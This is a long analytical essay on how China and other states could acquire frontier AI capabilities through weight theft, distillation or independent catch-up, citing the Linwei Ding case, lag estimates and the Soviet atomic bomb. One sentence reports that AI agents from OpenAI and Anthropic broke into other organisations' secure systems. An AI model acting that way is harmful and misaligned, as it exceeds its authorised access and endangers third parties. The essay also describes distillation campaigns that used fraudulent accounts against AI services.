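Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Experts who think companies can't protect themselves usually want the government to help, but if the agencies are also behind, that help may be of little use in the next year or two.

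### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows a theft from a leading AI developer in much more detail. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps the chips in its data centres run AI efficiently. He copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000.

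The files described Google's AI infrastructure: the design of two generations of its own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips bought from other companies, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release on the verdict, also mentions a networking component that Google designed for these machines. None of the charges was about model weights.

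These files would have helped a Chinese company build a data centre like Google's, but the company would still have had to get the chips, construct the centre and train a model in it. If Google had published the weights of one of its models, the company would have had a working model but learned little about the data centre. The case is therefore weak evidence about how easily someone could steal weights, though it is much better evidence about how long an insider can go unnoticed.

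In June 2022, a few weeks after the first uploads, the head of a young Chinese technology company wrote to Ding offering him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding went to China that October and stayed for five months, and from December he took part in the company's fundraising meetings. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, which proposed to build software for large clusters of AI chips. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. When he pitched the new company in Beijing that November, entry records made it appear that he was at work in his Google building in California.

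Google's monitoring detected him once, when he uploaded more files on December 2, 2023. An investigator questioned him six days later. He said that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files, and Google didn't find them. On December 14 he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and on December 26 he resigned.

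Three days later, according to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing. He had presented himself there as the head of a Chinese start-up. Investigators then reviewed the records of his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI carried out its first search on January 6, the day before his flight.

Google therefore discovered the main theft 19 months after it began and almost eight months after the last of those uploads. Its data-loss system had been logging transfers all along, and the company had already questioned Ding about one set of files, but it checked the older records only after a tip from outside. Aschenbrenner thought Google might have the best security of all the AI laboratories.

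A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay over $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit reports that he was also fined $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business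 network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

It isn't clear that anyone gained a capability from the theft. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, and Ding's own sales pitches suggest that he meant to use them. But if the documents never left his private account, the theft didn't help anyone acquire the technology sooner.

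Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but a "systematic, brazen effort" at sentencing (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the first is closer to the truth, an amateur went undetected for a year and a half, and a trained agent with government backing ought to do better. But 2,000 pages of documents are tiny compared with a model. If the documents took up 100 megabytes, Kimi K3's weights are more than 15,000 times as large, so a system that missed the documents might well detect the theft of the weights.

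### The record of stolen weights

*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report by Alper, says that few cases of stolen weights are publicly known. The weights of the first Llama model leaked in 2023, but Meta had already shared them with outside researchers. No public evidence shows that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model.

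On September 30, 2026, Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their companies' weights, and asked what they were doing to prevent it. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click, and that a hostile group without a state behind it could use stolen weights to endanger all of humanity. Alper reports that neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately replied to requests for comment.

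Full answers would be valuable because a list of failed attempts would show how hard foreign services are trying. The lack of known thefts would be much stronger evidence that the defences work if dozens of serious attempts had failed than if almost none had been made. But companies can only report the attempts they noticed.

### What the absence of known thefts is worth

The lack of known thefts is some evidence that states are not stealing weights all the time, even though a good spy leaves no trace. If they were, somebody would probably slip up now and then. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a successful theft would become public, which some simple arithmetic can illustrate.

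Suppose five companies had weights worth stealing in each year from 2023 to 2025, which makes 15 company-years. Let *p* be the chance that a state steals the weights of a given company in a given year, and *d* the chance that the public would have heard about such a theft by now. If the company-years are independent, the chance that the public would have heard of no thefts is (1 − *pd*)¹⁵, which falls below 5% once *pd* is greater than about 0.18. Values of *p* and *d* whose product is above that limit are hard to reconcile with the absence of any publicly known theft.

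If every theft became public, the limit would mean that *p* is at most 18%. If half of them did, *p* could be as high as 36%, and if a quarter did, 72%. If fewer than 18% did, the public record wouldn't rule out that every company has its weights stolen every year, or even Andreessen's nightly downloads.

The record can still make a high rate less likely without ruling it out. Suppose someone thinks *p* is equally likely to be 50% or 5%, and expects the public to hear about a quarter of thefts. The chance of 15 company-years without a known theft is about 13% if *p* is 50%, and about 83% if it is 5%. This person should therefore lower the probability of the high rate from 50% to about 14%. If only one company's three years count, perhaps because the five companies have similar weaknesses and face the same few spy services, the probability should fall only to about 41%.

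The cases above suggest that *d* is low, at least in the first year or two. OpenAI knew about the 2023 break-in more than a year before the public did. Google took 19 months to discover Ding, and needed a tip to do so. A company that finds a theft may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and an intelligence agency that finds one may classify what it knows. A foreign service that has the weights will want to keep the theft secret so that nobody fixes the weakness it exploited. A value between 10% and 50% seems reasonable for *d*, but this is a guess, and it can't take into account thefts that were never discovered.

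OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese developers distilling American models, which suggests that those developers didn't have the weights. Distillation is a laborious way to copy a model, and a company that already had the weights would have much less reason to do it. We can't infer much from this about the Chinese intelligence services, which might have the weights and not share them.

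### A range for the theft rate

Nobody has measured the theft rate, so any estimate relies on judgement about how hard a state would try and how likely it would be to succeed. A leading intelligence service might have a 10% to 50% chance of making a particular American developer's weights a top priority in a given year. If it does, Aschenbrenner's expert thought it would probably succeed, which might mean a 50% to 70% chance. If it doesn't, there is perhaps a 2% to 10% chance that its routine spying gets the weights anyway.

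The low figures give 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 7% per year. The high figures give 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%. Since the inputs are so rough, 5% to 40% per year is a fair range for the chance that a state like China steals the weights of a leading closed model. Someone who needs a single number could use 15%.

A rate well below 5% is hard to believe. Intelligence services have broken into better-protected places than AI laboratories, and until recently the laboratories didn't claim to be able to stop them. A rate well above 40% would mean that states steal from most of the leading companies every couple of years. That would fit the record if few thefts come to light, but it would also require China to have been making an all-out effort. Aschenbrenner, who is about as worried as anyone, doubted in 2024 that it was. His view may be out of date, because members of Congress now say in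 public letters, which Chinese officials can read, that a lead in AI could depend on one file.

Other acquirers have lower rates. A smaller state without a first-rate intelligence service would have to get past security at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, which should usually stop its attacks, so about 1% to 5% per year seems reasonable. North Korea, which has very capable hackers for a poor country, belongs at the top of that range or above it. A rival company would risk prison sentences for its staff and lawsuits against anything it built, and it would have trouble explaining where its new model came from, so 1% may be too high for a company acting alone. A Chinese company could also receive stolen weights from its government. Its rate would then depend on the government's, but it would be lower because the government might prefer not to share the weights.

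The rate of theft could change quickly in either direction. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that groups associated with states use AI tools in cyberattacks, which should make break-ins easier. AI systems can also attack without orders. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their own AI agents broke into other organisations' secure systems, and such an agent already runs inside the company trying to guard the weights. Defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses first, and better hardware would help them, so it's unclear which side will gain more.

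An annual rate also doesn't show how the risk changes over time. The risk is probably concentrated at the beginning, because a foreign service that already has a spy in place may get a new model the week training ends. It is then probably fairly low for a while, because a service starting from nothing may need a year or more to get in.

Leaving that complication aside, the chance of at least one successful theft over three years is about 14% at the low end of the range and 78% at the high end. Over six months, it is between 2.5% and 23%. Even if a spy is already in place and the whole first year's risk falls in the first week, the chance is at most 40%. So if China could build an equally good model itself within six months, theft would usually not be faster, but it might well be if building one would take three years.

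## How soon rivals get there without a break-in

A rival that can't steal a model may still be able to build one as good. It can do its own research, use methods that others have published, start from open weights, and train on the answers of the model it wants to match. The time this takes, called the catch-up lag, is four to eight months for leading models, according to recent estimates. If they are right, China will usually have an equally good model before its spies could be expected to steal the original.

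### Copying a model through its answers

A company can use distillation to make its model better at repairing software. It might send a stronger model a hundred thousand faulty programs, keep the repairs that work, and train its own model to write repairs like them. It can also have the stronger model invent practice problems or grade the weaker model's attempts.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil models for research. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

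Training a model on another model's answers doesn't take an enormous amount of data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on the answers of its own R1, whereas training such models from scratch takes trillions of words. But the smaller models had already learned a great deal, and the examples mostly trained them to reason through problems step by step, so a company without a decent model of its own can't expect the same result.

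Having a model's weights is much better than distilling it. Whoever downloads or steals the weights has the whole model, and it performs exactly as well as the original. A distiller gets only the answers to its questions, and then has to train a model on them that may be too small or too weak to learn what they contain. If the original refuses to help with a subject, the distiller gets no answers on it. Paid services also usually hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is some of the most useful training material for hard problems.

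Published weights also make distillation easier. The distiller can run the model on its own chips, where nobody can cut off its access. It can read the model's hidden reasoning and record the probability the model assigned to every possible next word, which carries more information than the chosen word alone.

Rivals can't distill a model until its developer lets outsiders use it. A model used only inside the company can still be stolen, but not distilled. How much an open release helps rivals therefore depends partly on whether the developer would otherwise have kept the model in-house or sold access to it, which also allows distillation.

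### The accusations against Chinese developers

In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service, according to Just Security. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said after R1's launch that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China. The memo described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", as quoted in Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the committee that April.

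Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave much more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the questions concerned programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria and write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given.

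Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers instead. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

If an average exchange runs to 2,000 tokens, 13 million exchanges come to 26 billion tokens, well under 1% of a large model's original training data. They could still matter a lot, because developers use such answers in the last stage of training, where they need much less data and its quality matters more. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less significant, at about a fifth of the number of examples it used in its own R1 distillation, though it may have had others that Anthropic did not detect or that came from other companies' models.

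Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, the data attached to requests and information from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. This is fairly specific evidence that the questioning took place, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it argued for chip export controls in the same post.

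The post goes further and claims that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic could count the questions, but it couldn't observe how much the answers improved the models trained on them, and it published no estimate. It has since accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

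The US government made the same accusation in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, warned that "industrial-scale" campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

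In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web lists the models each company allegedly copied. For example, Moonshot allegedly took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models starting in mid-2025, and Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

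The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop models. They also argued that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of the data it obtained through distillation. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had replied to the earlier accusations by saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

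According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used trick prompts to get models to reveal where they came from. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest that both models were trained on the output of American rivals, but the internet is full of chatbot text, and a model trained on ordinary web pages can also learn to call itself by another's name.

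### Where Kimi K3 came from

The argument intensified when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On July 22, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale. He also alleged that it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers were used to train K3.

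The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had claimed that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, and another model trained on enough of that text may reproduce it. Finding a watermark would be better evidence than a model's answer about its own origin, but outsiders would have to see the government's analysis to judge the claim.

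Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically to Kratsios that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes his post along with researchers who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". Some of them also pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which affects whether distillation is theft but not how much time it saves.

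Xian is right that nobody trains a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in two weeks, so most of K3's abilities can't have come from Fable 5. But the last stage of training is much shorter, and Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers there. MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within a day. The 15 days are counted from Fable 5's return to service, but Anthropic's system card for the model is dated June 9, and if Moonshot had access then, it had about five weeks. The dates also don't rule out distillation from older models, which Moonshot had allegedly been querying for a year.

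K3's weak point is hacking, where the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well behind the best American models. The assessment was a joint work of two government bodies that test advanced models, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most severe kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none.

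The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that these results fit the distillation charge. If Moonshot had learned heavily from services that refuse to help with hacking, it would have had few good hacking answers to copy, which would explain the results. But K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot focused on other skills. K3 still beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, and once completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

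On September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Two American developers and three agencies now make similar claims about the company, so Moonshot probably trained on American models' answers to some extent. How much K3 gained from this is unknown, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* acknowledges even while arguing for a tougher policy towards China. The new design and training methods described in Moonshot's technical report presumably account for part of the result. Nobody outside the company can say whether K3 would have come out a month or a year later without distillation.

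### How far behind the followers are

How quickly followers catch up is easier to measure than how they do it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compares open models with closed ones. It published its main estimate in May 2026 as *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and its *Open-weight models* lists later ones. In July, AISI made a similar comparison for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI (2026) compared the best Chinese models with the best American ones when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

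| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The best open model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open model with the highest score and measured the time since the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better.

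The result depends a good deal on what "clearly better" means. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as caught up if the model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. By that standard, an open model that is probably somewhat worse than a closed one still counts as its equal. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

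Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. That is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 18, 2025 (153.5). On the stricter test, K2.6 was therefore about five months behind at release, and the lag grew by a day each day until a better open model replaced it.

Epoch also found that the best open model trailed the best closed one by 8 points on average, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, which is another reason to treat four months as the low end.

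CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It assumes that the chance of a model solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

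V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, but on CAISI's tests it looked like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Part of the difference comes from unpublished tests. V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a well-known set of science questions, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished programming test. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, more easily than for an unpublished one.

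*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public tests show. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months would give CAISI's estimate of eight. The analysis also notes that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too big.

AISI tested models on 70 tasks, each requiring one hacking skill. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with ten years' experience, and every model got five attempts. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. AISI also used a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months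 older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than single-skill tasks. The result also doesn't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

For most of 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the followers seem to have narrowed the gap in hacking. But AISI warned that this might not last, because in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the biggest jumps it had seen, and no open model had matched them. K3 still fell short of them in July.

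By the end of September, however, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry also reports. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months is for the same model. Lyptus Research had earlier estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder. So even an unusually large jump seems to have given the closed models about the usual lead.

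### What the lag means for a particular state

These are lags between models, and a state's own lag may be longer or shorter. For China, CAISI's comparison is more relevant than Epoch's or AISI's because it compares countries. A Chinese company may keep its best model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, but the state might still be able to use it. China could therefore be less far behind than the best open model. In practice, most of the leading open models are Chinese, and China's lag is similar to that of open models.

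A state without a strong AI industry gets powerful AI by downloading it. If Chinese companies publish a model that matches Claude or GPT six months after those come out, Iran and North Korea can have it just as soon, even if they could never have built it. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing, a smaller state's lag might grow to several years, though China's own would hardly change. Companies that build their products on other people's models depend on these releases in the same way.

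All the estimates count from the day a developer puts a model on the market. American companies have usually finished a model some time before that, and Epoch notes that they don't always release their best ones. Counting from the market date is right when the choice is between publishing a model's weights and selling access to it from the same day. But if the developer would otherwise keep the model in-house for another year, rivals couldn't distil it or measure themselves against it during that time, and the estimates are little help in predicting how long they would take to catch up.

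The lag also varies between abilities. In July, K3 was close to the best American models at command-line work but produced none of the worst kind of browser attack, so the lag for such attacks was likely to be longer.

### Cheaper training and scarce chips

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why followers catch up even without copying. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the cost of training a model to a given level falls every year. The access effect is that more companies and states can afford to reach that level. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders can use the same savings to train something better with their existing budgets, so they stay ahead.

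If efficiency triples every year, for example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power reaches the leader's present level in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3), when efficiency has risen tenfold. By then the leader, using the same chips, has ten times its present effective computing power. If the rival also doubles its supply of chips every year, its effective computing power grows sixfold a year, and it reaches the leader's present level in only about 15 months.

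The performance effect matters for who leads, but a release decision depends mainly on the access effect. A state that always trails by eight months still gets each capability eight months after the leader. The leader's later progress doesn't take that capability away, though it may give the leader's side better defences against it.

The actual lag is much shorter than this simple model implies. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher in January 2026 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 86 times fewer. At a threefold improvement per year, efficiency would have less than doubled in those six and a half months. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips wastefully. But GPT-5 also took about 11 times as many operations to train as K2.5, which scored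 a little lower.

So something else must have helped. Moonshot may have had better methods than xAI, and it could use what DeepSeek and others had published. It may have prepared more for the tests. It may also have saved computing power through distillation, by training on answers from models whose own training Anthropic or OpenAI had paid for. The figures don't show which of these factors helped, but together they gave Moonshot far more than a normal half-year of progress.

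Chinese developers nevertheless complain that they can't get enough chips. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, put the requirement for training a frontier model at 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. Huawei was able to supply just 16,000. According to Transformer, Huawei expects to make 750,000 this year for all Chinese AI companies, so DeepSeek alone wanted more than a quarter of them. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now.

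With 8% of the chips, a training run takes 12.5 times as long. A run that Liang had planned for three months would take more than three years, and his competitors would have moved on to newer models long before it ended. In practice, he would train a smaller model and try to make up the difference with better methods. The remarks are second-hand, and a chief executive asking investors for patience has some reason to stress what is outside his control. But they fit what other evidence suggests about Chinese chip production, including China's willingness to buy Nvidia's chips wherever it can.

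Those foreign chips are one reason the shortage hasn't stopped K3 and similar models. Kratsios claims that Moonshot used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Thailand, and Transformer considers it almost certain that the company trained K3 on Blackwell chips, either smuggled or rented abroad. If the United States closed these routes, the lag would probably grow, especially for models that need much more computing power than today's. Distillation would ease the shortage but not remove it, because a distiller still needs chips to train and run its own model.

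The past lag is thus an uncertain guide to the next few years. More chips or better distillation would shorten it, while tighter chip supply or the countermeasures American developers are now trying would lengthen it. The September advisory recommends secretly giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, though The Next Web points out that some innocent customers would also get these worse answers.

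### Counting each route once

Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of how long China takes to match the general ability of a leading American model offered as a paid service, and six months is a reasonable single figure. Chinese companies' distillation of American models is not a reason to shorten the estimate because, if the accusations are right, they were already doing it when Epoch, AISI and CAISI measured the lag. The measured lag also reflects whatever they gained from Llama and other open releases.

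Suppose the lag is six months and distillation has saved Chinese developers two. The six months already reflect that saving, so the lag without distillation would be eight months. Subtracting the two months again would give four, which is too low. The eight-month figure applies to a model that the developer doesn't offer to outsiders at all, but even that may be a little high, because rivals could still distil older models and other companies' models.

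If one developer withheld one model, rivals would still benefit from earlier open releases, because they have already downloaded those models. If every leading developer stopped publishing weights and methods, followers would gradually lose that benefit and the lag would grow. The measured lag of four to eight months can therefore inform a decision about a single release, but it probably understates how much a general policy of secrecy would delay China.

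## The Soviet atomic bomb: a published report and a spy ring

Estimates of how fast AI developers catch up cover only a few years, and they don't show how much a rival took from others and how much it worked out for itself. The record of the Soviet atomic bomb is much fuller. Soviet scientists learned American secrets from a book the US government had published and from spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They tested their own bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan.

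There were two ways to make an atomic bomb. One used uranium-235, a form of uranium that makes up 0.7% of the natural metal. Separating it took enormous factories, but the bomb itself was simple because it only had to fire one piece of uranium into another. The other way used plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium sits in a running nuclear reactor. Chemists could extract plutonium much more cheaply, but it needed a more difficult bomb, in which explosives squeezed a plutonium core evenly from all sides, a method called implosion. The United States used a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

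### What the United States published

On August 11, 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department gave the press the Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and was known for his strictness about secrecy, had commissioned the report, and President Truman had approved its release.

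Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes two motives for publishing the report. The project's scientific leaders thought that citizens needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves wanted to limit what the bomb's workers disclosed. There had been about 500,000 of them, and many would soon go home and talk. They could freely discuss anything in the report, but risked prosecution if they discussed anything else. Groves preferred to release some information on his own terms rather than lose much more through thousands of small leaks. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the atomic spies, gives another reason, a feeling that the Soviets could easily get most of the contents anyway. Zuckerberg made much the same argument about AI in 2024.

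The censors' rules included a rough test of how long an outsider would need to discover a fact. Smyth could include a useful fact if competent scientists already knew it or could guess it, or if it had no real bearing on making bombs. He could also include it if 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. This test is sensible for a single fact, but judging facts one at a time underestimates how much a whole book reveals. If the report contained fifty facts that each needed such a team, finding them all within a year would take 750 scientists, while the entire Soviet programme had about 20 in 1943.

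The report described the scale of the effort, the methods of separating uranium, the reactors and the production of plutonium. It left out implosion and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. Groves thought the technical details were the real secrets, while his critics thought a rival would save a lot of time just by knowing which approaches had worked. In 1947, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the publication "a serious breach of security".

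Historians still disagree about how much the report helped the Soviet Union. Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, thinks the critics were more right than wrong. He describes the report as a guide to separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers who joined the project. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks it would have greatly helped many other countries but was of relatively little use to the Soviets. They already knew much of its content from their spies, and mainly used it to confirm the spies' reports.

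Both may be right, because very few people in the Soviet Union could see the spies' reports. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, wasn't allowed to tell his colleagues about them. He probably learned little from the Smyth Report, but he could give it to everyone. A Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation in January 1946. Publication can therefore speed up the work even of a rival that has already stolen the same information, if it has to keep the theft secret from its own engineers.

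The translation shows how closely Soviet readers had studied the original report, because it includes a sentence that was later cut. Splitting atoms leaves by-products that can stop a reactor's chain reaction, a problem called poisoning. In the first version of the report, of which the army printed about 1,000 copies, Smyth wrote that an unforeseen effect of this kind had nearly prevented America's plutonium reactors from operating. Groves considered this a borderline secret and cut the sentence before Princeton University Press published its edition in September 1945.

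The Russian translators named the Princeton edition as their main source, but their text includes the sentence deleted from that edition, word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had gone through the report in great detail. Ord writes that the deletion itself alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. That is plausible, though a careful translator might also restore a missing sentence for completeness. Groves couldn't take the information back once 1,000 copies were in circulation, and his attempt to do so may have drawn attention to it.

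### What the spies delivered

Ord gives the dates at which Soviet intelligence received the most important secrets, with question marks where the source is uncertain.

| Date | Spy | Information |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross | Summary of a British report on building a bomb |
| March 1943 | Klaus Fuchs (?) | Reactors can run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb |
| February 1945 | Donald Maclean (?) | The United States and Britain are buying up the world's uranium |
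| March 1945 | Unknown | Implosion could be useful |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass | Details of the explosives and the trigger for implosion |
| October 1945 | Klaus Fuchs | Very detailed description of the implosion bomb |

Some of the dates are disputed. The New York Review of Books, in a 1995 review of a history of the Soviet bomb, dates Fuchs's detailed description to June 1945. Ord also writes that Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bombs were designed, described implosion to the Soviets in October 1944.

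The spies supplied extensive technical detail. *Notes on Dark Sun*, about a book by the historian Richard Rhodes, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports in the intelligence service's safes after the war. The reports covered experiments, reactor designs and equipment for separating uranium. In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, the physicist Frank von Hippel points out that readers of the Smyth Report had to fill in the details themselves, whereas Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviets the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

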